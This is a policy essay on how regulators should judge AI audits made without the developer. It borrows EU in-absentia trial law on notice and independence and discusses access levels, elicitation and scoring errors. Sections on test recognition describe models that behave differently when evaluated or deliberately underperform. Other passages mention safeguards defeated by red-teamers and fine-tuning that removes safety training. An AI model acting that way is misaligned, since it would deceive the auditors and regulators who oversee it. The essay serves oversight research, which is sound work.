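Governments' AI institutes have had an international network since November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

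In February 2026, the network published eight points of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- define their objectives before they start;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose test settings that suit the purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its everyday performance;
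- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and design tests that reflect real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The network's members had not settled whether evaluations should start from a theory of how harm could occur, what evaluators should prioritise, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them.

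Neither list covers what makes an evaluator independent, or when one institute should rely on another's results. Bodies that answer to ten different governments may find it easier to agree about statistics than about each other's independence. The consensus is also narrow, since NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presents it as a set of practices for automated evaluations.

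The network completed its first detailed guidance in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's subjects as choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, getting models to show what they can do, and running and recording tests. The guidance helps a regulator judge an audit's methods, but it is of little help in judging the auditor.

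According to UK AISI, Canada's institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible, but would let evaluators withhold dangerous details such as test questions about biological weapons or techniques for defeating safeguards. The exception is sensible, but it means a regulator must rely most on the auditor's word where the risks are greatest.

### Who ran the models in the joint tests

Membership of the network might substitute for the equal standing of EU courts if its members are equal in practice. Adan and colleagues tested how equal they are by examining the published reports of the network's three joint exercises. The first was a pilot in November 2024, the second covered languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and the third covered AI agents in July 2025. For each exercise, they recorded what each institute contributed to the design, whether it ran any models and what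 credit it received. This produced 29 records rather than 30, because the United States took no part in the third exercise.

| Institutes | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises led, in whole or part | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| United States, Japan | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea, EU AI Office | 2 each | 0 | 1 each |
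| Canada, Kenya | 2 each | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and provided the scoring instructions. Canada's role was similar to Kenya's, so national wealth does not fully explain how the work was divided.

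The automated scoring was also weak for some languages. In the second exercise, the scoring model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. In the third, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% depending on the scoring model, and was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could check the Kiswahili answers, but India had no institute in the network to check the Telugu and Hindi ones.

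The study relies entirely on documents, and the reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than the others'. The pilot report named only its three leaders. Adan and colleagues also cannot tell whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models, because an institute might reasonably choose to specialise in translation and analysis.

Even with those limits, the study gives good reason not to treat the institutes as interchangeable. A report with ten institutes' names on it may contain only one or two institutes' measurements. One of the others could later vouch for the result without being able to repeat the test. A regulator should give more weight to cases where a second institute ran the model separately, as Japan's and Australia's did in the second exercise. In its second step, the CJEU similarly looks at the particular court that will try the case.

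The first two exercises also show little about how the institutes deal with reluctant developers, because they tested models that anyone could download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the pilot.

### How taking part can compromise the auditor

A defendant who comes to court cannot cut the judge's salary, pick a different judge for the next case or edit the judgment, but a developer that takes part in an audit may be able to do something close to all three. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information under private contracts, and can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an assessment loses independence, or at least credibility, if the developer has too much control over the evaluators' access, notes or records.

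Money and the prospect of future work also put pressure on auditors. The Federation of American Scientists complains that companies select the vendors who assess them. That is a fair description of much of the invited work, though it overlooks auditors who work without an invitation. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. An evaluator who expects to need access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of this one, even if the company never mentions it.

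Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. This would make auditors less dependent on any one company, although the money would still come from the industry.

All this is evidence of incentives. Direct evidence that auditors soften their findings is much harder to find, because a softened report looks like any other. One recent case points the other way. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes how UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours, its experts found a method that defeated the safeguards across the board. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but UK AISI was unable to test the final version properly, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. The institute still reported the flaw, so working with the developer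 had evidently not silenced it.

An auditor that works without the developer has no contract with the developer to renew and no draft to submit for redaction, so the developer's absence can make an audit more independent. This differs from a criminal trial, since under Article 4a the defendant's absence never makes the foreign judgment more reliable. A regulator that marked down every audit for the developer's absence would favour the auditors over whom developers have the most influence.

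This advantage is easy to overstate, though, because an auditor can appear independent and still depend on the company. Adan and colleagues describe Uhura, a set of tests in six African languages designed by a community of African researchers. The team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic and published its results independently. But OpenAI had provided free credits for using its models, and several of the co-authors worked there. Strictly speaking, then, the developer did participate, but a regulator would have to read the acknowledgements to know that. Similar credits are common in academic research, and the commercial programmes that Adan and colleagues reviewed do not disclose what restrictions they place on publication.

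### Hostile, rival and government auditors

An auditor who is independent of the developer may still be biased. A competitor could pay for an audit of a rival's model, and a campaign group that audits a model may raise more money if its findings are alarming. The CJEU expects judges to keep an equal distance from both sides, but an auditor working without the developer may have close ties to one of them.

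Governments have interests too. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also promotes American business, and its unflattering finding on DeepSeek V4 Pro suited that purpose whether or not it was correct. UK AISI is also part of a government department. Both institutes would probably fail the CJEU's rule on prosecutors if regulators applied it to AI audits, because neither is formally protected from ministerial influence.

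That rule would be too strict for AI audits. Most of the organisations that can test advanced models belong to a government or have ties to the industry, so a regulator that excluded them all would have few audits left to consider. The rule is also less necessary than in criminal law, because another laboratory can often rerun a test, particularly if the model's files are public, whereas a foreign court cannot rerun a trial to find out whether the judge was biased.

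Rerunning a test will not reveal what the auditor left out. A hostile auditor could run two hundred tests and publish only the ten worst results, and a friendly one could publish only the ten best. Each published result would hold up if the test were rerun, but the overall impression would still be false.

A finding therefore deserves more trust when the institute's own government would dislike it than when that government would welcome it. China is not in the network, and if the positions were reversed, many European officials would hesitate to rely on a Chinese state institute's finding that an American model was weak. If they would demand a repeat of that test, they should also demand a repeat of CAISI's.

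### Checks that an authority can make now

The European system presumes that a foreign court is independent and leaves it to the objector to show otherwise. For AI audits, the burden should be on the auditor, because none of the three supports for that presumption exists yet. This need not be onerous. A regulator can put five questions to an auditor in one letter and check many of the answers against public records:

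- Who owns, governs and funds the auditor, and did any payment depend on the result?
- Have the people who did the work recently been employed by the developer or a competitor, or do they have an offer from one?
- Could anyone outside the audit team, including a minister, have changed, delayed or blocked the report?
- Which organisation ran the model, on whose account or computers, and could it do so again?
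- Has the auditor listed every test it ran, including those it left out of the report?

If an answer is worrying, the regulator can adapt the CJEU's two steps, asking first whether the auditor has a general interest in the outcome and then whether that interest could have affected this particular audit. For example, CAISI's place in the Commerce Department matters less for a score that anyone can reproduce than for a judgment about which tests to include. The regulator should ask the auditor for an explanation before deciding, just as an executing authority must ask the issuing authority.

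A report from an auditor that fails these checks can still prompt an inquiry. But the regulator should not treat the finding as settled until it has satisfactory answers to all five questions. If the auditor's government or funders stood to gain from the result, an organisation with no connection to them should also repeat the audit first.

These checks will miss some conflicts of interest, because a regulator cannot easily discover a donor's private shareholdings or an informal job offer. But the regulator can ask the auditor to sign its answers. If one proves false, the regulator then has a clear reason to reopen any decision that relied on the audit.

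## What the developer's absence costs the evidence

An honest, independent auditor can still be short of evidence. A criminal court that tries an absent defendant loses the defendant's account, but it can usually still get evidence from witnesses, laboratories and banks without the defendant's help. But an absent AI developer may hold the evidence the auditor needs. A closed model runs on computers the company controls, and an outside auditor has no power to demand access to it or to the company's training data, internal test results and logs of what users have asked.

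The comparison with trials in absentia is weakest here, because Article 4a sets no condition on how much evidence the court had. A receiving authority that copied it exactly could end up relying on an audit in which the developer was fully notified but the auditor saw almost no evidence.

### What each kind of access can support

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that the value of an audit depends on the auditor's access, and distinguish four main kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer), and lets the auditor fine-tune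 the model (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers the company's records.

An auditor working without the developer has black-box access to a product, or white-box access to a model whose files anyone can download. Any further access depends on the developer.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box access to a public product | Ask questions, try to defeat the safeguards, compare answers across users | The product did this, at this rate, for this kind of prompt | The product never does this; the model lacks the ability |
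| Downloadable weights | All of that on a fixed copy, plus fine-tuning and a look inside | What the model can do once someone removes its safeguards; stronger evidence that an ability is missing | How the company's own hosted version behaves; what the training data contained |
| A closed model's internals, opened by the developer | The same techniques, plus separate tests of the filters | How capable the model is without its filters, and how much the filters add | Whether the company follows its own safety rules |
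| Company records | Compare the company's statements with its data, logs and internal tests | What the company knew and did | How the model behaves in situations nobody recorded |

Black-box tests can reveal a failure but cannot prove that none exists, because a chatbot accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Casper and colleagues point out that these tests also cannot separate a model from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may have declined, or a filter may have blocked a correct answer. The difference matters if the company also sells the model without the filter.

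Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that tailors its answers to users' political opinions. An auditor with black-box access can only collect answers and look for this pattern, while one with access to the activations can also check whether the model represents users as conservative or liberal. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the two, that is much better evidence than the answers alone that it won't tailor them to users' politics.

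Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more positive about black-box access, which they consider the minimum for any audit. Its results come from the system itself, so nobody can dispute whether a document or diagram describes the right model. They accept that such tests don't reveal a developer's intentions or practices, but they doubt that auditors often need full access.

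More recent measurements suggest that how much the developer's absence weakens the evidence depends on what the audit is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues trained small programs to carry out three audit tasks with varying amounts of access and data. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries reduced the error by up to 0.10. Seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, so an outsider can do this kind of audit well.

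Lie detection benefited more from access. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector given 3,000 example replies but no access to the model's inner layers scored 0.90, while one given only 100 replies and access to a single inner layer scored 0.92. But even with full access, detectors averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data.

Their third task was to detect a company that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Detectors that saw outputs alone did no better than chance, however many queries they made. The experiment used small classifiers, so the figures may not carry over to chatbots. The trick also works only if the company recognises the auditor, which is harder if the auditor uses ordinary accounts and does not announce itself.

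Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that a willing developer can supply a version of the model without refusal training, switch off the filters, show the model's step-by-step reasoning and explain which tools the finished product will have. They grade outside access from AL1 to AL3, and an auditor with only the public product has less access than AL1, the lowest grade. Safeguards may hide the model's capabilities, and query limits may leave the auditor with too few answers for reliable statistics.

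An uninvited auditor does gain time, because nobody sets a deadline. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. But by the time an uninvited auditor can test a model, the public is already using it.

Being able to download a model's weights removes most of an outside auditor's disadvantage. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, complain that outside evaluation mostly amounts to "asking a machine whether it is safe". They list methods that deeper access allows, such as searching for hidden triggers and comparing a model's safety before and after fine-tuning.

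Testing a model after fine-tuning is particularly informative. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Anyone who downloads a model can do the same, so the test measures a real risk. CAISI could run this test on DeepSeek V4 Pro without asking DeepSeek.

Auditors need a company's records to support claims about its conduct. Researchers have found child-abuse material in widely used training datasets, but they could look only because the datasets were public. An outside test can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but not that the company knew. Even records leave some doubt. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest, which is not yet feasible. If an audit made without the developer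 accuses it of negligence, the authority should keep the test results but set the accusation aside until it has used its own powers to get the records.

### Why weak testing understates a model

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Developers have an advantage with their own models because they know how they trained them, while an outsider has to experiment. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration. It describes such claims as typical of the literature. It also cites Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models, which observed that models that fail when asked a bare question often succeed with better prompts and tools.

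An audit made without the developer is more likely to understate a model's dangerous abilities than to overstate them. If an auditor gets a model to write a working attack on a bank's software, nothing the developer could have added would undo that result. But if the auditor fails, someone with better tools may later succeed, so a finding of "none" reflects the auditor's effort as much as the model's abilities. Kimi K3's average result in the simulated network attack is therefore best read as a minimum.

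The developer's absence from an audit of dangerous abilities casts doubt mainly on a clean result, whereas a defendant's absence from a criminal trial casts doubt mainly on a conviction. A mistaken clean result also harms people who don't know they have a reason to protest.

However, an adverse finding can rest on what a model failed to do. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind the leading models, which counts against it with some buyers, but better elicitation might narrow the gap. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, which reduces the risk of understating the model's abilities but does not remove it. An authority should therefore ask whether better testing could reverse a finding. If it could, the developer's absence matters, whether the finding is favourable or adverse.

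A test result may also overstate the danger outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations of chemical and biological risk generally examine one AI tool at a time, whereas a real project might use several and would involve much besides AI. It concludes that nobody can yet tell whether these evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. When a model answers difficult questions about viruses, an authority still needs further evidence before concluding that the model would help someone make a weapon.

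### When an adverse finding is unsafe

Mistakes in the settings, the scoring, the version or the source of the model can produce a false adverse finding. The developer would often be the first to notice these mistakes.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some test questions because of its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports the effect on its results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the testing company Vals AI let another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions that Fable 5 had refused, the score was 93.18%. Counting the refusals as failures gave 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to ninety-fourth. The lower figure may fairly describe the product for a scientist who uses it without that fallback, but it greatly understates what the model knows. The higher figure includes answers from Opus 4.8. A report that gave either figure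 without explaining how refusals were handled would mislead its readers.

Much smaller scoring errors can do as much damage. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to check whether hosting companies serve the models they advertise. One method flagged a model from the French company Mistral in every trial because the hosting service had dropped the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to about 21%.

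An accurate finding can also become outdated. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers may change a model's weights, safety policies or serving software while its name and the connection to it (the API) stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, from hourly checks of 189 APIs over more than four months. Two hosting companies told the researchers that they could not share details, and one added that it made changes regularly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want every report to state the conditions under which its findings hold.

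The auditor may never have tested the named model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to AI models, whose services appear in 187 research papers. Most of their authors worked in places such as China, where some American companies do not sell access. The researchers examined three resellers closely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 connections they checked, 11 failed a test of the model's identity.

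Scores for harmful answers were too low through some resellers and nearly double the official figure through others, so using a reseller's copy can make either a favourable or an adverse finding unreliable. Auditors in countries where a developer does not operate are probably the most likely to use a reseller and the least likely to get the developer's help.

### Checking which model an API serves

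An auditor can check some of this without the developer. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) turned the problem into a statistical one: whether the answers from an API and the answers from a copy known to be authentic follow the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues developed a version that needs only one answer from the API for each prompt:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the API, and runs each prompt 100 times on an authentic copy.
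2. A program scores every answer by how far down the authentic copy's list of likely next words each of its words appears.
3. The program ranks each API answer among the 100 local answers to the same prompt. If it scores higher than 30 of them, its rank is 0.30.
4. If the API serves the same model, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together more than chance would explain, the API is probably serving something else.

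Because the prompts look like normal use, a dishonest provider cannot easily spot the test and send those queries to the real model. The researchers also simulated providers that swapped the model for only some of their traffic, and averaged the detection rate over every possible share. On average, the test detected hidden instructions that disable a model's safeguards 86% to 90% of the time, heavily compressed (4-bit) copies 39% to 64% of the time, and lighter 8-bit compression only 5% to 13% of the time. On real services, it flagged the copies of a small Llama model at two hosting companies in more than 95% of trials.

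A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a failure, as with most tests in this field. The method also works only for open-weight models, because it requires an authentic copy and only the developer has one of a closed model. Zhang and colleagues compared resellers with the official service and looked for each model's characteristic style of answering, but they stress that a match supports a model's identity without proving it. The simplest precaution for an auditor of a closed model is to buy access directly from the developer and record the dates.

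### A constructed example with 500 prompts

Suppose an auditor draws 500 requests at random from a large pool of plain English requests for a phishing email and sends each to a chatbot in a new conversation. The arithmetic in this invented example applies to any audit of this form.

In one version, the chatbot refuses all 500 requests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^500. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so the auditor can give 0.6% as a 95% upper bound on the rate. A chatbot that fails on one in a thousand such requests, on average, would still refuse all 500 about 61% of the time.

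An authority can record from this result that this version rarely writes a phishing email when someone simply asks for one, and it could reasonably inspect other products first. It could not tell the public that the chatbot will not write phishing emails, since a rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 of them from a million requests. The bound applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so the auditor has learned nothing about requests in Polish, long conversations or attempts to disguise the purpose. UK AISI's experts needed six hours of deliberate attack to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards, and 500 plain requests might never have revealed the weakness.

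The prompts must also be independent. If the auditor wrote 50 requests and reworded each one ten times, the results within each group of ten would probably be similar. In the worst case, the audit would amount to only 50 independent tests, and the upper bound would rise to about 5.8%.

In the other version, the chatbot writes the email 30 times, an observed rate of 6%. The 95% interval is about 4.2% to 8.4% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. This result is enough to reject a company's claim that the chatbot always refuses, or that it fails less than 1% of the time. It also justifies an inquiry and a demand for an explanation. It does not show that the chatbot is worse than its rivals unless the auditor sent them the same requests.

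Scoring errors affect the two versions differently. A person can read 30 apparent failures in an afternoon and discard any that the scoring program got wrong. To confirm that there were no failures, someone would have to check all 500 answers, or at least a good sample.

Cen and Alur compare an audit to a legal case, with a starting presumption and a burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. In this example, the authority has to choose the presumption, and it should do so before it sees the result. If it presumes that at least 1% of requests succeed, 500 refusals are enough to overturn the presumption. For a more dangerous product, it might set the threshold at 0.1%, and the auditor would then need about 3,000 refusals in a row.

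### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it does with real users. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model in each closed family did best, and companies have released stronger models since.

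A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes research in which adding remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly. But it also cites a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models in which similar edits had at most small effects on the models' answers.

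If a model behaves better when tested, a favourable finding is less reliable, but an adverse one still holds. Li and colleagues point out that a model can also behave worse in tests, because it detects that a simulation has no real consequences. An adverse finding about how a model tends to behave is therefore less secure than one about what it can do. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities, which is another reason to distrust a result of "none found".

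Without the developer, auditors have fewer ways to check whether a model recognises a test. Some look for remarks about testing in the model's reasoning, but companies often hide the reasoning or show only a summary. *Propensity Inference* (2026) had to limit this check to models whose reasoning was consistently available. Even UK AISI does not always get the full reasoning. For the institute's sabotage tests, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had it for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 can often do so. Methods that examine a model's internals avoid this problem, but outsiders cannot use them on closed models.

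A model can recognise a test even when the developer helps the auditor. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which cites an Anthropic document, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. An uninvited auditor may be better at avoiding this, since messages written in the style of a 13-year-old and sent from an ordinary account probably look less like an evaluation than a standard benchmark does.

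Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure how recognisable their tests are and publish the result with their findings. Their method needs only black-box access, so the developer's absence does not justify omitting this measurement.

### Questions for the audit report

For a demonstrated failure, the authority should concentrate on the version, the settings and the scoring. For a finding that a model cannot or does not do something, it also needs good answers about elicitation, the choice of prompts and test recognition. The report should let it answer these questions:

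- Which version of the model did the auditor test, on what dates and through whose service? If the auditor used a reseller, has anyone repeated the decisive tests through the official service or on the original files?
- What access did the auditor have, and does every conclusion stay within what that access can support?
- Which settings, tools and instructions did the auditor use, and did a filter or another model produce any of the answers?
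- How much time and skill went into elicitation, and could better testing reverse the finding?
- How did the auditor choose the prompts, how many were independent, and what is the margin of error?
- Who or what scored the answers, and did a person check the failures and a sample of the passes?
- How easily could the model tell that it was being tested, and how did the auditor find out?
- Has the developer changed the model or its safeguards since the test?

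## Whether the developer was told

A developer could often clear up a wrong setting or an outdated version in a single email, but only if it knows about the audit. Article 4a also begins with notice. Its first condition, Article 4a(1)(a), has these elements:

- The defendant received a summons in person, giving the date and place of the trial, or "actually received official information" about both by other means.
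- If the information came by other means, it is "unequivocally established" that the defendant knew of the scheduled trial.
- Someone warned the defendant that the court might decide without them.
- All this happened in due time, which the Council of the European Union explains in the preamble as early enough for the defendant to take part and mount an effective defence.

An issuing authority that relies on other means must also explain on the warrant form how it knows that the condition holds.

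### The summons that a grandfather accepted

In 2016 the CJEU considered how much proof this takes. Poland wanted the Netherlands to surrender Paweł Dworzecki to serve three prison sentences, and he had not attended the trial that led to one of them. According to Eurojust's *Case-law by the Court of Justice of the EU on the European* (2021), the authorities had sent the summons to the address he had given them, where his grandfather took it and promised to pass it on.

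The CJEU held that this did not in itself satisfy Article 4a, because the warrant did not show whether or when the grandfather had kept his promise. The issuing authority must state its evidence that the defendant actually received the information. It cannot rely only on a national rule that counts delivery to a relative as valid, because the terms in Article 4a mean the same throughout the EU. According to FRA's *CJEU* (2016), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, the advocate general who advised the court wanted executing authorities to verify these guarantees independently.

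InAbsentiEAW's *In Absentia Convictions and the EAW Process* (2019) points out that the ruling does not exclude indirect delivery. The best proof that the summons arrived may come from the defendant. InAbsentiEAW's *Improving Mutual Recognition of European Arrest* (2020), a study of practice in six member states, gives the example of a defendant who writes to ask for an adjournment and mentions having received the summons. Similarly, a developer that asks an auditor for two more weeks proves that it knew about the audit.

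The study also found that issuing authorities sometimes tick the box for a summons in person when the person was notified in another way that national law treats as equivalent. Audit reports can be imprecise in the same way, since "we contacted the company" could mean a meeting with its head of safety or a message sent through a customer service form. A receiving authority should ask who was contacted, when, and what they replied.

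### Vague knowledge

Ismet Sejdovic disappeared from his home soon after a killing for which eyewitnesses blamed him. Italy argued that he must have known or suspected that the police wanted him. The European Court of Human Rights replied that "vague and informal knowledge cannot suffice", and that Italy's argument assumed he was guilty. A court-appointed lawyer had received the documents, but Sejdovic said he never knew he had this lawyer.

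The judges did allow for other proof that a defendant knew about the proceedings, such as a public statement that he would not answer a summons he had heard about from someone else.

Every large developer knows that outsiders test its models, and some hear rumours about a particular audit, but this does not help a developer correct a mistake in an audit it has not seen. If its chief scientist publishes a detailed rebuttal of a leaked draft, however, the developer plainly knows about the findings, and an authority can start the period for a reply no later than the day the rebuttal was published.

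The judgment also covers what a defendant must be told. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles defendants to prompt and detailed information about the accusation, in a language they understand. It would not be enough to email a developer that its model "has safety problems" without giving details. An auditor can write in English to a Chinese company that publishes its technical reports in English, but a small laboratory may need a translation.

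### A lawyer authorised to accept documents

The CJEU reached the opposite conclusion in *Höldermann*, decided in May 2026. A Polish court had sentenced a German man, SO, to a year in prison for taking part in an organised criminal group. He attended only a few of the first-instance hearings and did not attend his appeal hearing, where a lawyer from his defence counsel's firm represented him. SO had named his counsel's office as his address for service, and the summons went there.

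The Court of Justice of the European Union held that sending the summons to that office amounted to informing SO himself. It expressly contrasted this with handing a summons to a third party. The case concerned the condition on legal representation in the law on transferring prison sentences, but that condition uses the same words about awareness of the trial as Article 4a. Kanstinger (2026), in *ECJ*, adds that the lawyer had authority to conduct the defence and to accept documents.

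Before this ruling, Dutch experts quoted in InAbsentiEAW doubted that delivery to an authorised recipient was enough, since it does not show when the defendant received the summons. *Höldermann* removes that doubt when the recipient is a defence lawyer, though perhaps not for other recipients. The distinction makes sense because SO had chosen the lawyer for this purpose, and lawyers have a professional duty to keep their clients informed.

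SO did not need to know the hearing date when he appointed his counsel, as long as the information arrived in due time. A developer could likewise name one contact for all future audits.

### Who can receive notice for a company

A company cannot be handed a summons in person, so someone has to receive it on the company's behalf. *Dworzecki* and *Höldermann* together suggest a workable rule. Notice should count as soon as it is delivered if the developer chose the recipient for this kind of message. Otherwise, it should count only once there is evidence that the message reached someone able to answer it.

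Many developers publish a security contact for reports of flaws. A report that users can defeat a chatbot's safeguards belongs there if the company's policy covers such reports. A finding that the chatbot gives worse advice to women could wait for weeks in a queue meant for software bugs. The legal department can answer for the company on any subject, but may need time to find the right engineer. The auditor can easily write to both and ask a person to confirm receipt, because an automatic reply doesn't show that anyone has read the report. Giving the report to a press officer or salesperson, like giving a summons to a defendant's grandfather, doesn't prove that it reached the right person.

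Notifying a local subsidiary is usually a poor way to tell the developer about an audit. The Unified Patent Court (2024), which hears patent disputes for many EU states, ruled that a claimant generally cannot serve a company in China through another company in its group, and should normally first try to serve it in China under the Hague Convention, a treaty on sending court documents abroad. An AI auditor is not suing anyone, so it need not use the treaty. But a European sales office may have no contact with the people who trained the model, and the auditor can easily email headquarters.

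If the developer denies having received anything, the auditor should produce the message and any reply. In arrest warrant cases, by contrast, Irish judges accept what the issuing authority has certified unless the wanted person offers cogent evidence of a mistake, according to InAbsentiEAW. That deference depends on trust between courts, and AI auditors have not yet earned similar trust.

### The authorised representative under Article 54

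Article 54 of the AI Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, in writing, before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy and cooperates with the AI Office. Its mandate must allow the AI Office and national authorities to contact it about compliance with the act, in addition to or instead of the developer.

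When one of those authorities sends a message, the representative's role is much like that of SO's lawyer. A campaign group or an American institute cannot assume this applies to its own letters, because Article 54 does not oblige the representative to accept them. It can still send the representative a copy, but it needs proof that the copy reached the developer.

In an earlier ruling, *Covaci* (2015), the CJEU let states require defendants living abroad to appoint someone to accept penalty orders for them, provided that the defendants still had the full period in which to object. InAbsentiEAW interprets this to mean that the period begins when the defendant actually receives the order. An authority that writes to a developer's representative could similarly count the developer's time from the day the letter reached headquarters.

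Many developers have no such representative:

- Developers established in the EU do not need one.
- Developers that do not place a model on the EU market have no duty to appoint one.
- For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- Developers of free and open-source models are exempt if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

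The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, so the exemption mostly helps developers of smaller open models. Outsiders can test these models most easily, but may have the most trouble finding someone to notify.

### How hard each side tried

The preamble to the 2009 reform lets authorities consider how diligent the defendant was in receiving information. In *Khuzdar*, decided on the same day as *Höldermann*, the CJEU said they should pay particular attention to the diligence of both the defendant and the public authorities.

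National rules often presume that a defendant knows about the trial. If a defendant in Poland twice fails to collect a summons after officials leave a notice, Polish law treats that as giving up the right to attend. InAbsentiEAW questions whether such presumptions comply with *Dworzecki*. It also criticises sending a summons abroad by ordinary post, because the sender may never learn whether the address was current or whether the recipient read the letter. Similarly, an auditor who emails a developer twice and gets no reply cannot be sure that the address was current or that anyone read the emails.

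A developer that publishes a working contact and answers its messages is therefore entitled to expect auditors to use it. One that offers no contact, or lets its mailbox fill up, has a much weaker complaint if an auditor tried several reasonable addresses. But this is still carelessness, and under *Khuzdar* a court may treat a person as informed only on precise and objective evidence of deliberate avoidance.

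Regulators also have to try to reach the developer. In Colozza's case, the authorities already had the address that the court had failed to find. A regulator that already corresponds with a developer should not accept an auditor's bounced email as proof that nobody could reach the company.

### Enough time, and a warning about silence

Article 4a does not fix a number of days. A developer needs time to find out which version was running, repeat some of the tests and agree on a reply. The Commission's minimum of 21 days for answering its preliminary findings is also a sensible default for outside auditors. A journalist's request for comment by the end of the day would not meet the standard, though it may be acceptable in journalism.

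The warning matters because a developer's silence can have consequences. In *Sejdovic*, the European Court of Human Rights held that conduct counts as an implied waiver only if the person could reasonably have foreseen its consequences. A company that ignores a student's email about a class project cannot foresee that a regulator will ban its product as a result. An auditor rarely knows who will use its report, so an authority that wants to do more with the report than the auditor announced should itself write to the developer.

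The notice must also concern the audit that produced the results. Article 4a refers to the trial "which resulted in the decision", and the CJEU held in *Tupikas* (2017) that, in a case with several stages, this means the stage that finally settles guilt and sentence after a full re-examination. Likewise, a developer that received a draft in March has not been notified of different results from a newer version in June.

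The auditor should include the following in the notice:

- the model, version, test dates and method, in as much detail as the audit report will give, with enough examples for the developer to reproduce the result;
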